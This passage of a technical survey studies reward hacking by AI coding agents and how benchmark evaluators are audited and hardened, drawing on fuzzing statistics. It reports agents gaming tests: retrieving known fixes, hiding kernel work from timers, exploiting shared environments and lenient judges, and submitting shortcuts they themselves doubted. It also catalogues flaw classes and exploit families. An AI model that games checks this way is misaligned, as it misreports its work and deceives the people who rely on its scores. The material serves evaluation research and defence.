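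The coin-flip task shows how much luck alone can raise the best score in a long search. Its smallest version has 20 visible test rows. If an agent tries 100 unrelated sets of guesses, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one scores 75 per cent or higher (15 of the 20 rows), even though the task allows no skill. In the largest version, with 20,000 rows, the best of 100 guesses typically stays below 51 per cent. On a large test set, the best of 10 guesses lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so each tenfold increase in trials adds less than the one before. Plotted against tenfold increases in trials, pure overfitting would therefore produce a gently bending curve, which could easily be mistaken for fuzzing's straight line if there were only a few measurements.

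An agent can search deliberately instead of relying on luck. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* describes agents that submitted both possible labels for a held-out example and compared the scores to learn which was correct. This kind of attack gets stronger with every trial because the agent retains each label it learns, so the formula for independent trials does not account for it.

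*BAITBENCH* gave each run a single time budget, so it does not show how hacking varies with search length. The closest evidence is a comparison between runs of the same model on the same kind of task. In a randomly chosen pair of one hacking and one honest run, the hacking run had kept more score-improving edits about 76 per cent of the time. This may be because repeated selection leads to exploits, or equally because an exploit raises the score, which causes the agent to keep more edits.

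Warnings made little difference. An explicit rule against leaks and other shortcuts lowered the average hacking rate from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent, mostly because GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 points. In cases where the agent hacked both with and without the rule, it openly questioned the shortcut's validity but still submitted the solution 26.5 per cent of the time with the rule and 9.7 per cent without it. Asking the agent to judge the validity of every experiment as it went had no clear effect.

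The researchers had first tried the original autoresearch loop and saw no clear cheating from any of five agents. They then told the agents that a funding decision depended on the result and set impossible targets, but still found none. They suggest this is because autoresearch imposes a strict procedure and because there is always another legitimate adjustment to try. The runs were few, but they fit the pattern in which agents work honestly as long as they can keep finding legitimate things to try.

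### Looking up the fix

On coding benchmarks, the most common shortcut is to find the answer instead of working it out, which is possible because the benchmarks use real bugs that developers have already fixed. In *Shortcutting the Fix* (September 2026), Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues searched complete logs for attempts to get the fix from the internet, the project's later history or the model's memory of its training data. They ran three open-weight models on 300 tasks in nine programming languages from SWE-bench Multilingual, and on 113 tasks from DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with longer jobs. They had removed the later history from the agents' copies of the projects.

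| Model, on SWE-bench Multilingual | Attempts with internet | Successes with internet | Attempts without | Successes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7% | 43.8% | 58.7% | 25.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7% | 71.2% | 83.3% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1% | 79.2% | 91.0% | 34.0% |

Without internet access, the models made almost as many attempts but succeeded far less often. The attempt rate is therefore a poor estimate of the per-trial probability of success, which also depends on whether there is anything to find. On DeepSWE, attempts were nearly as common, at 55.5 to 89.1 per cent, but two of the three models never succeeded without the internet.

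Telling the models to produce an original solution, and listing the forbidden sources, cut attempts to 9.4–14.2 per cent on the first benchmark and 0.9–10.3 per cent on the second. This is consistent with Roth and colleagues' finding that warnings work best when they name the hack. The three models that took the tests also judged the logs, by majority vote, and people who checked a sample agreed with them on 87.8 per cent of attempts.

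Ludwig and colleagues ran each task three times independently, so their data reflect repeated sampling more than a longer search. On DeepSWE, the gains from repetition came mostly from honest solutions. With the originality instruction and internet access, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 44.5 per cent of tasks in a single run and 71.7 per cent in at least one of three runs, and successful lookups contributed to only 0.6 per cent of runs.

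A longer single run carries a different risk. In November, *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested nine models three times each on 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, the video tool FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The agents could read the code but not change it, they had no internet access, and the machine held no later version of the code. They usually began with an honest attempt and started to look for the answer when that stalled. They searched the project's history first, then its less accessible internal records, and finally the rest of the disk. An agent therefore becomes more likely to attempt an exploit within a trial as its honest options run out, whereas a fuzzer's inputs do not become more dangerous because earlier ones failed.

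The harder tasks tended to draw attempts from more models, but Gui measures difficulty indirectly, by how much the reward varies between repeated tries. That variation is low both for tasks that models always solve and for tasks they never solve.

### Older and newer models

Gui's results allow a rough comparison between model generations. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, excluding one about a broken build where searching the machine is normal work, Kimi K2.7 showed no suspicious behaviour, while the newer Kimi K3 showed it on three. MiniMax M2.7 and the newer M3.1-Flash each showed it on eight, but on those tasks M3.1-Flash averaged more than twice as many kinds of search per task. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no suspicious behaviour on any of the 20 tasks, apart from ordinary package checks on the broken build. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that users reported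 in earlier ones.

That conclusion is too broad. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report from the coding company Cursor, found that 63 per cent of Opus 4.8's correct fixes on SWE-bench Pro, at its "Max" setting, came from retrieving the known solution. When Cursor sealed the repository history and restricted internet access, the model's scores dropped sharply. The two results are compatible, because a model may use an answer that is easy to find without searching the disk for a hidden one. Gui's agents had no fix within reach, and Gui does not count routine browsing of the full history or recall from training as cheating.

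Jain claims more broadly that smarter models are becoming more resourceful at hacking coding benchmarks. SpecBench found smaller gaps in stronger models, but most of the failures it recorded were mistakes, which skill reduces, whereas finding a leaked fix takes skill. None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Gray Swan's rates for those models come from separate runs, so they don't show how the models behave over hundreds of steps against one evaluator.

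## Searching for loopholes on purpose in order to close them

Software companies fuzz their own programs to find crashes before attackers do. Evaluator developers can do the same by having agents attack an evaluator before anyone relies on its scores. In such an audit, a false pass is useful because it goes to whoever repairs the evaluator instead of reaching a user as finished work. But false passes and correct solutions look the same in the log, so the audit's figures are only as reliable as the auditor's method of telling them apart.

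### BenchJack and its eight classes of flaw

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, avoid the difficulty by attacking benchmarks with programs that don't attempt the task, so every pass is false. Their system, BenchJack, has a coding agent work in three stages. The agent first works out how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, and where the evaluator reads anything the scored agent could have written. It then searches the code for eight classes of flaw, which the researchers drew from earlier incidents. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it.

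| Class of flaw | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Shared environment | The agent works where the evaluator later runs, so its changes can affect the scoring |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solutions |
| Output treated as code | The evaluator executes text that the agent supplies |
| Persuadable judge | Nothing separates the agent's answer from the instructions of the model that judges it |
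| Loose matching | The evaluator accepts any answer that contains the expected words |
| Gaps in scoring logic | The evaluator skips a check or treats an error as a pass |
| Unverified results | The evaluator trusts a log or result file that the agent could have written |
| Excess permissions | The agent has powers it doesn't need, which makes other flaws easier to exploit |

An exploit counts only if it works under conditions a real model would face. It must start the benchmark with the official command, use a default or minimal agent, rely only on information and actions available in a normal run, and leave the benchmark unmodified beforehand. The auditing agent then checks its scripts against these rules and records only the tasks on which the exploit worked.

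BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten well-known benchmarks and produced a working exploit for each benchmark. The exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine and somewhat under 90 per cent on AgentBench. They are stronger evidence than the flaw count, because flaws that no exploit uses are supported only by the agent's reading of the code.

Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Environments shared by the agent and the evaluator were less common than gaps in scoring logic, but one shared environment could open a whole benchmark to the same exploit. A benchmark author with limited time should therefore separate the agent from the evaluator before looking for errors in individual tasks.

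A second coding agent then patched the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues put these four through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of hackable tasks, which had been near 100 per cent on most of the four, fell below 10 per cent on all of them and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

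The four benchmarks had already responded well to a first patch, so we can't assume the other six would give the same results. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, for instance, the agent and the tests share an environment, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such designs need rebuilding. The zeros mean only that BenchJack, which had found the earlier flaws, didn't find any more.

### The hacker-fixer loop

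BenchJack's loop has an attacker and a repairer. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) adds a third agent, a solver, to protect honest solutions. Before the loop starts, the solver gets up to four attempts at the task, and the researchers drop any task it cannot solve. Each round then has three steps.

1. The hacker tries up to three times to pass the evaluator without doing the task. Later attempts can draw on summaries of the failed ones.
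2. The fixer reads the successful attack and edits the evaluator to reject it. It can also decide that the attack was really an honest solution and leave the evaluator alone.
3. The solver attempts the task against the edited evaluator. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the fixer gets the record of the failure and tries again.

The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row within a round, or after ten rounds. For most of the run, the hacker can read the evaluator's code, which the agents it stands in for will not be able to do. Fixers working on different tasks also share repairs to common scoring code. One KernelBench evaluator ended up with repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

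Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tested the results against stronger models. In some test attacks, the attacker received a description of a publicly reported exploit as a hint.

| Benchmark and model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attack with hint | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attack without hint | 76% | 0% |
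| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | Attack without hint | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attack with hint | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attack without hint | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Honest attempt | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench tasks all use the same evaluator, so the zeros are results for one well-repaired program. Progress was slower on the 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, which each have their own tests. Some of their loopholes can't be closed by tests that run inside the test machine. For example, one task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, which such tests can't distinguish from an ordinary deletion.

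The October successor to this work, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, begins by moving the evaluator to a separate machine and copying over only the files it needs for scoring. On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, this step cut Claude Opus 5's success rate per attack from 69.9 to 30.1 per cent, and the loop then cut it to 12.1 per cent. When Opus 5 could read the evaluator's code, the two steps together lowered its success rate only from 99.3 to 63.1 per cent. The repairs therefore give much less protection if the code leaks or the agent can infer it.

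### How many environments are hackable

The hacker-fixer loop grew out of a large collection of attacks. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran more than 40,000 attacks on 1,860 command-line tasks, an average of over 21 per task. They found at least one apparent hack in 395 tasks, attacked those tasks again, and confirmed 331 as hackable, with 3,632 successful hacks.

In June the same six researchers reported 323 hackable environments, eight fewer than before, but the same 3,632 hacks. Neither paper explains the difference. Three of the missing environments come from SETA, the largest source, and five from the Terminal-Bench family. Since the number of hacks did not change, the researchers probably merged duplicate tasks instead of rejecting attacks. The June paper says 16 per cent of 1,968 tasks are hackable, but that total counts 108 tasks twice, and the share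 of distinct tasks is 17 per cent.

The October paper's 409 hackable tasks appear to come from the same attacks. Yet its count for Terminal-Bench 2.0 is 47 of 89 tasks, compared with 13 in the June paper. The reported share of hackable tasks therefore depends on the researchers' criteria as well as the quality of the evaluators.

About 62 per cent of the hacks in *Terminal Wrench* passed the tests with a program that contained no real logic, while 12 per cent replaced system tools or libraries. The categories overlap, but these figures suggest that missing tests are a bigger problem on these tasks than direct interference with scoring.

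A quarter of the attempts that passed were honest solutions, although the prompt had told the models to cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,027 of these 1,216 solutions. Bercovich and colleagues used a language model as a judge to separate the honest solutions from the hacks. The manual check of 49 hacked tasks could catch honest work that the judge had wrongly labelled as a hack, but it provides little evidence about hacks that the judge had labelled honest.

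### Comparing attacks with the correct fix

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) at first overstated how many tasks could be hacked, because it counted some correct patches as hacks. The paper audits training environments, the tasks and tests that reward a model during reinforcement learning. In June it reported that 28.6 per cent of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted a wrong patch. Rajan later compared each passing patch with the project's real fix, first by text and then by running both on the same inputs. In three of the 14 tasks counted as hackable, only the real fix had passed, so the corrected rate is 22.4 per cent.

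The attacker in that test was Claude Sonnet 4. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate rises to an average of 57.8 per cent over three runs. Both attackers saw the first 30 lines of the real fix and were told to avoid it. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate falls to 32.0 per cent, and 31 per cent of its passing "exploits" are the real fix. A patch that behaves differently from the real fix may be a valid alternative. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the rates are 8.2 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 per cent for Sonnet 5.5.

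The correction to the repairs was larger. The June version reported nine of 11 tasks repaired, based on a language model's judgment. When Rajan ran the new tests, 61.9 per cent of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the real fix. In the version of the loop that skipped this check, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but only one repair had worked, so code that a model writes to close a loophole needs testing as much as the code it replaces.

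Rajan also examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and been used to train an open coding agent. A reviewing model judged 6.9 per cent of them to be wrong fixes. In R2E-Gym, another set of training environments, between two and four of 16 usable tasks were hackable. By November Rajan had found 324 wrong fixes in the coding agent's training data, and had tests for 290 of them that accept the real fix and reject the wrong one.

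### An optimiser as the auditor

NVIDIA found loopholes in its kernel benchmark with an agent that had not been told to cheat. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran the agent on every problem to produce fast kernels, partly to get strong solutions to compare others with. Their checks flagged 14.5 per cent of the agent's submissions as reward hacking, a figure that excludes any exploits the checks missed.

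The exploits fell into three families. Some hid work from the timer by running it elsewhere on the machine. Others computed a result once and returned the stored copy during timing. A third group tampered with the timing functions or calculated with less precision than the problem required. Lin and colleagues responded by checking running threads, using fresh random inputs, shifting memory addresses, testing that the timing functions were unchanged, and tightening tolerances. They also removed problems whose wording allowed a shortcut.

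Each problem has a calculated lower limit on running time, based on how fast the processor can compute and move data. If a kernel runs faster than this limit, Lin and colleagues inspect both the kernel and the calculation. Like the area limit in the circle-packing problem, this check catches only impossible results. Because new exploits still appear, a person reviews any kernel before it becomes a new baseline.

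### Whether patching converges

Fuzzing theory predicts that each new loophole takes more trials to find than the last, if the searcher stays the same and the repairs add no new flaws. Several of these results fit this prediction. Attack success fell in every round on BenchJack's four benchmarks and at every measured checkpoint in the October study.

But loopholes can remain even as attacks succeed less often. On KernelBench, the test attacks failed from round eight onward, while the hacker inside the loop was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds (counting rounds that only imported shared repairs).

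Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. A language model proposes strategies under rules for matters such as airline tickets or drug patents, and a second model simulates and scores the outcome. Reinforcement learning trains the first model towards higher scores, and strategies that break a rule get no reward. Whenever a strategy exploits a loophole, the system adds a new rule against it to the next prompt.

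Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of these environments. The model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes per environment, and the total kept growing until the end. Later strategies often kept the original mechanism but complied with the wording of the new rule. The researchers conclude that the cycle of discovery and patching does not stabilize.

Their other figures are more encouraging. The five searches reached their best scores in rounds 0, 1, 12, 36 and 50, so none improved on its best score in the second half. In the last round, no strategies passed in four of the five environments, and 17 per cent passed in the fifth. The patches evidently made exploitation harder and less rewarding, but did not end it.

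The settings also differ in ways that make it easier to keep finding loopholes in SocioHack. Its patches are sentences that a language model interprets, while the hacker-fixer loop changes code that runs the same way each time. SocioHack never repairs the scoring, so exploiting the underlying mechanism is still rewarded. Training also changes the searcher from round to round, while the fuzzing law assumes that the searcher stays the same. In the ordinary 10-round runs on rules drawn from real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61 per cent of the known loopholes. An untrained model with the same number of attempts and the same growing list of patches rediscovered 43 per cent.

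Fuzzing research predicts a growing total in any case. The disagreement is about how fast the total grows, which the total alone cannot show. The following hypothetical searches each find 64 loopholes in 80 equal-sized rounds.

| New loopholes in rounds | 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–40 | 41–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant number per round | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Constant number per doubling | 40 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
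| Levelling off | 56 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues report continued discoveries, which rules out the last pattern for their environments but not the second. To decide between the first two, researchers would need to count the trials and new loopholes in each round and group the loopholes by mechanism. If 65 strategies share five mechanisms, the search has found five loopholes that the patches have repeatedly failed to close.

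Running each new exploit against the original evaluator would also help separate old loopholes from flaws that patches introduced. An exploit that works there uses an old loophole that the search was slow to reach, as fuzzing predicts, while one that fails there probably depends on a patch. If patches add flaws as fast as they remove them, the process never converges. Running an untrained searcher in parallel would show how much of the continued discovery comes from learning.

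Rajan's repeated attacks come closest to such data, though without patching between runs. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks in three runs. In total it hacked 35 different tasks, 29 of them in at least two runs. Averaged over the possible orders of the runs, the first finds 28.3 hackable tasks, the second adds 4.7 and the third adds 2.0. New finds drop steeply, but these figures, like the kernel study's percentages, are based on tasks rather than loopholes.

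Repairing the evaluator between attacks seems to work better than repairing it once. The October study compared its loop with a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks, using Opus 5 with access to the evaluator's code as the attacker. When repairs had to pass the checks that protect honest solutions, 63.1 per cent of attacks still worked after the full loop and 83.3 per cent after the single repair. Without those checks, the single repair left 72.5 per cent working. An attacker who keeps succeeding through one loophole has no need to look for another, much as easy bugs in a fuzzed program hide the rest.

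### What an auditing agent can miss

An audit finds only the loopholes that its own agent can reach. In one version of the KernelBench experiment, the hacker could not read the evaluator's code and the fixers did not share repairs. The hacker gave up after two rounds, so the loop classed the evaluator as robust. Claude Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61 per cent of the attacks it made without hints, the same rate as before the repairs.

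Access to the code partly compensates for an auditor's weakness. On one KernelBench task, a weaker hacker with access to the code twice discovered how to slow down the reference program, which made its own kernel look faster. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without the code, did not find this loophole in 49 attempts.

Telling an agent to cheat also directs its search toward shortcuts, so the agent may overlook a wrong answer that an honest agent would reach by misunderstanding the task. NVIDIA's method is less exposed to this problem because its auditor had the same goal as the agents that the benchmark would later score.

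Evaluators can also be tested without an agent, which costs less. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways, such as scaling the values or shuffling rows, and submitted all 780 versions to the real evaluators. Five evaluators accepted output that was clearly wrong. A red-team agent had finished four of those five tasks and failed to hack any of them. This method is close to ordinary fuzzing, but has the advantage that the tester knows in advance which outputs should fail.

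Human review also misses loopholes. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineering hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version and found 23 that still accepted a hack.

Authors could estimate what an auditor misses by planting loopholes and counting how many the auditor finds. Roth and colleagues planted loopholes to measure how often agents cheat, but the same files could test an auditor. This estimate would apply mainly to loopholes like the planted ones.

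### Honest work that stricter checks reject

An evaluator that rejects everything has no false passes, so a low attack success rate means little without the pass rate for honest work. In the KernelBench run, the final evaluator stopped every test attack but also rejected every honest kernel. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution, which never used PyTorch's standard method for loading custom kernels. The reference solution therefore still passed when the fixers blocked that method along with the exploits.

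The researchers then showed a model one honest kernel that had failed and asked for the smallest edit to the evaluator that would let it pass. Honest pass rates returned to 98 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, and the attacks still failed. Making the same edit to the round-five evaluator raised Gemini's attack success rate without hints from zero to 61 per cent, so that evaluator had been blocking many attacks only because it was too strict.

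When the loop included a working solver, honest passes on Terminal-Bench fell by less, but they still dropped 11 percentage points, or about a seventh. Unhinted attacks fell by more than half. In a task about repairing a logistic regression, the fixer added a test that compared the program's gradients with a reference. The test caught programs that faked convergence, but it also rejected solutions that added regularisation, a common and legitimate technique.

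A single solver can show only that one honest route remains open. In the October study, the researchers therefore replay a collection of earlier honest solutions against every repair, have a model review the change, and run a fresh solver on the task. Opus 5's honest pass rate fell only from 93.1 to 91.2 per cent. With the single-repair method, the honest pass rate was 83.0 per cent without these checks and 93.8 per cent with them.

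SOL-ExecBench forbids kernels from running work in several parallel streams, because agents had used streams to hide work from the timer. Lin and colleagues accept that the ban also rules out some legitimate optimisations, but they expect those optimisations to matter little for large kernels.

Rejecting honest work can also make cheating more likely. Agents in Gui's study usually tried an honest solution first and looked for the answer when that stalled. If a repaired evaluator rejects a correct solution, an agent that can see the result has a reason to look for a loophole.

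## How strong an evaluator must be for a given search budget

A clean audit limits how easy any remaining loopholes in an evaluator can be to hit, though it doesn't prove that there are none. Suppose an auditor runs *m* independent trials, examines every candidate that passes and finds no false pass. Let *p* be the chance that a single trial hits any loophole. The audit is clean with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ, which drops below 5 per cent once *p* is above roughly 3/*m*. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is at most 3/*m*, or 0.3 per cent after 1,000 clean trials.

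### The audit budget

The probability that a later search of *n* trials hits at least one loophole is about *np* when *np* is small. To keep this risk at or below 5 per cent, *p* must be at most about 0.05/*n*. If a clean audit is the only evidence about *p*, then 3/*m* must not exceed 0.05/*n*, so *m* must be at least 60*n*.

| Trials in the search | Highest tolerable per-trial probability | Clean audit trials needed |
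|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 600 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 600,000 |

Gray Swan reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 0.8 per cent of its runs. An agent with that rate could make only six runs within the 5 per cent limit.

An audit no longer than the search guarantees almost nothing. With *m* = *n*, the bound on *p* is 3/*n*, and at that value the search would hit a loophole 95 per cent of the time. The factor of 60 is cautious because it assumes *p* is at its upper bound. An auditor who initially treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely would put the chance of the search hitting a loophole at *n*/(*m* + *n* + 1). That is about 50 per cent when the audit is as long as the search, and 5 per cent with 19 audit trials per search trial. The lower ratio of 19 depends on the starting assumption, which the auditor cannot check from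 the audit.

Fuzzing teams can get much stricter guarantees because their trials are short. Böhme describes a client who wants the chance of finding a vulnerability to be at most 10⁻⁸ per input. The 3/*m* rule requires 300 million inputs that reveal no vulnerability, which take three and a half days to run at one millisecond each. The same number of five-minute trials, like those in Karpathy's autoresearch loop, would take about 2,850 years on one machine.

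The bound also applies only to searchers about as capable as the auditor, or less so. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a research roadmap, limits such estimates to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer of similar or lower efficiency. An audit by last year's model therefore doesn't cover this year's model, and giving the searcher a new prompt or tool can also invalidate the audit.

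An auditor can save trials by telling the agent to attack. If the attacking agent is at least ten times as likely as the ordinary one to hit each remaining loophole, 6*n* clean attacks are enough. But nobody can measure that ratio for undiscovered loopholes, and it may be below one for loopholes that an agent hits by honest mistake.

The 3/*m* rule also requires *m* fresh trials after the last repair. After closing a loophole, the author can easily run all the stored audit candidates against the new version, but a clean result is weak evidence because the author wrote the repair to reject some of those candidates.

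### Estimating what an audit has missed

If an audit finds loopholes, the number it hit only once can be used to estimate the chance that the next trial will reveal a new one. The Good–Turing estimator, introduced in The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, divides the number of species (here, loopholes) seen exactly once by the number of trials.

If one trial were removed from the record and compared with the rest, it would count as new only if it hit a species that no other trial hit. The share of such trials in the record is a good estimate of the chance that the next trial will hit a new species.

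Suppose 1,000 audit trials hit several loopholes, five of them exactly once. The chance that the next trial hits an undiscovered loophole is then about 0.5 per cent, and the chance of at least one new loophole in the next 1,000 trials is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99 per cent. Closing every loophole found so far doesn't change these estimates, because they cover only loopholes the audit missed. The 0.5 per cent is rough because it rests on a count of only five. Sampling error could put the true figure anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.2 per cent, but even the lower figure leaves an 80 per cent chance of a new loophole.

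The estimator is accurate on average for the five-loophole evaluator from the chapter on growth curves. After 1,000 trials, the expected number of loopholes hit exactly once is 0.47, which gives an estimate of 0.047 per cent. The true chance that the next trial hits something new is also 0.047 per cent on average. But in a single audit, the number of loopholes hit exactly once is usually zero or one, so the estimate is usually either zero or 0.1 per cent. A single audit therefore gives only a rough estimate when an evaluator has few loopholes.

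The estimate is too high when one trial makes several discoveries at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates this with an invented program in which a rarely used branch leads through about 1,000 more pieces of code. When the hundredth input enters that branch, the number of pieces seen exactly once rises from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reach at least one such piece. There are only three, so the estimate becomes 0.03.

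They tested the remedy on eight real programs. In 24 hours of blackbox fuzzing on the font library FreeType, 425 pieces of code were reached exactly once, but only 59 inputs accounted for all of them. When the fuzzer doubled the total number of inputs, 58 of the additional ones reached new code. Over all eight programs, the corrected estimate's median error was about a fifth of the usual estimator's. The corrected estimate was less reliable when counts were small. Six hours into one run on the image library libpng, the estimate was nine new finds, but there was only one.

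The same correction applies to evaluators. If one candidate had exploited all five of the rare loopholes in the audit, the estimate would be 0.1 per cent instead of 0.5, and the chance of a new loophole in the next 1,000 trials would be 63 per cent.

When a fuzzing campaign has found no bugs, testers count newly reached code and treat the chance of reaching more as an upper limit on the chance of finding a bug. This works less well for an evaluator. In the sorting task, the set candidate takes the same path through the scoring code as an honest sort, so tracking the evaluator's branches would reveal nothing new when the candidate exploited the blind spot.

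### Estimates during an adaptive search

All these estimates assume that the chance of hitting each loophole stays fixed. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the error from this assumption adaptive bias. A greybox fuzzer becomes more likely to find a given bug as it collects useful inputs, so estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who trusts them may stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

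The program that crashes on "bug!" shows how large the error can be. Once the fuzzer has an input that begins with "bug", each new input is about four million times as likely to cause the crash as at the start. The early record of crashes would not reveal this increase. An evolutionary agent loop's chance of finding an exploit rises in the same way when it starts to breed from a candidate one edit away from that exploit.

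Lee and Böhme describe two corrections from the greybox study. The first counts only finds made since the fuzzer last added an input to its collection, because the probabilities stay constant between additions. The resulting estimate is sometimes still too low. The second, which did best in the greybox experiments, makes a separate estimate for each stored input and weights it by how often the fuzzer chooses that input to mutate. The estimated probability that a stored input will yield something new is 1 if the fuzzer has never mutated it, and 1/(*k* + 2) after *k* mutations with no singleton finds.

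That suits a fuzzer, which may mutate one input millions of times. An agent loop may try only ten edits of each parent. Ten edits without a find would give an estimated 8 per cent chance of a find per trial, which is too high to support any search of useful length.

There is also no settled rule for when the bias becomes negligible. One hypothesis is that this happens once the species seen exactly once no longer outnumber those seen exactly twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, February 2026) sets out a plan to test this on programs whose reachable code is known exactly.

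An auditor can avoid the problem by treating each complete search as one sample. If the auditor runs the whole loop 59 times from scratch, with *n* trials each time, and none of the 59 winners is a false pass, then the chance that a search returns a false pass is at most 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This holds however strongly the trials within each run depend on one another. It again takes about 60*n* trials, but the auditor has to examine only the 59 winners instead of every candidate that passed.

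### Held-out tests and the number of candidates

Held-out tests are a much cheaper safeguard, though against a narrower danger. Suppose the author draws *m* tests at random from all the cases that matter and keeps them from the search. For a single candidate, the chance that its pass rate on these tests differs from its true pass rate by more than *t* is at most 2e^(−2*mt*²), by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. For *n* candidates, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most *n* times as large. Setting the total equal to δ and solving for *t* shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's error is at most

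√(ln(2*n*/δ) / (2*m*))

With δ = 0.05, this gives the following figures.

| Candidates scored on the held-out tests | Largest error with 100 tests | Tests needed for an error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 points | 738 |
| 1,000 | 23 points | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 points | 3,501 |

The number of held-out tests needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, while the audit budget grows in direct proportion. A search that tries a thousand times as many candidates needs a thousand times the audit budget but less than three times as many held-out tests.

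A tighter bound applies to candidates that pass every held-out test. A candidate that fails a share *r* of all cases passes *m* random ones with probability (1 − *r*)ᵐ. So, with 95 per cent confidence, no candidate among *n* that has a perfect held-out score fails more than a share ln(20*n*)/*m* of all cases. With 100 tests, that limit is 10 per cent for 1,000 candidates and 17 per cent for a million.

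The relevant *n* is the number of candidates scored on the held-out tests, not the number the search tries. If the visible tests choose the winner and the held-out tests run once, on that winner alone, *n* is 1 even after a million trials. By the 3/*m* rule, a winner that passes all 100 held-out tests then has a failure rate of at most 3 per cent.

### Feeding held-out scores back

The bound fails once the search can use held-out scores to make its next candidate, because the candidates then depend on the tests. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on a leaderboard. Suppose the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are random, so that no method can do better than 50 per cent on new ones. The attacker submits 100 sets of random guesses on 100 held-out questions, reverses each set that scored below half, and takes a majority vote for each question.

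After this adjustment, each set alone is correct about 54 per cent of the time, but the vote scores about 79 per cent on average. The vote's true accuracy is still 50 per cent, so its score is about 29 points too high. For 101 candidates chosen without feedback, the bound on this error would have been 20 points.

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise to repeat that best score. Each submission then gives the search much less information. In *The reusable holdout*, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015) compare each result on the visible data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, the search gets only the visible result. Otherwise, it gets the held-out result with random noise added.

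Both methods let an operator reuse held-out data many times, but they need more of it. In Blum and Hardt's guarantee, the error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of held-out tests instead of the square root, so halving the error takes about eight times as many tests instead of four. Keeping a second held-out set for one final check may be simpler for an operator who can do so. Weco did something similar when it tested its rewritten agents on kernel tasks it had not used to select them.

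No version of the bound covers a blind spot that all the tests share, because the formula compares the sample only with the pool it came from. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found such a blind spot in *EvilGenie*, which withheld 30 per cent of the tests for each programming-contest problem, up to ten per problem. In three cases, Claude Code submitted a shortcut that worked for most inputs but did not solve the problem. Each shortcut passed both the visible and the held-out tests because they came from the same badly distributed set.

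Their held-out tests also rejected some honest work. Of the 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, seven were reward hacks and three were shortcuts of the kind just described. The other four were legitimate attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. Rejecting those four is right if the user only wants correct programs, but counting them as cheating would be wrong.

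### Locking the evaluator

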